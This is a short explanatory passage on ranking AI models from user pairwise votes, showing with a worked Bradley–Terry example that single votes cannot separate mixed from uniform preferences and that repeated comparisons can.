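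Having few votes per user also makes it hard to tell which policy is better for users on average. Suppose that 40 per cent of users prefer policy A by 5 on the Bradley–Terry utility scale, and the other 60 per cent prefer policy B by 2. On average A is better by 0.8, but it wins only 47 per cent of the votes. If every user instead preferred B by 0.125, A would also win 47 per cent. With one vote per user, the developer can't distinguish the two cases. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* studies how many times each user must repeat a comparison before the developer can rank models by average utility. In this example a second vote helps, because a user's two votes would agree 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.
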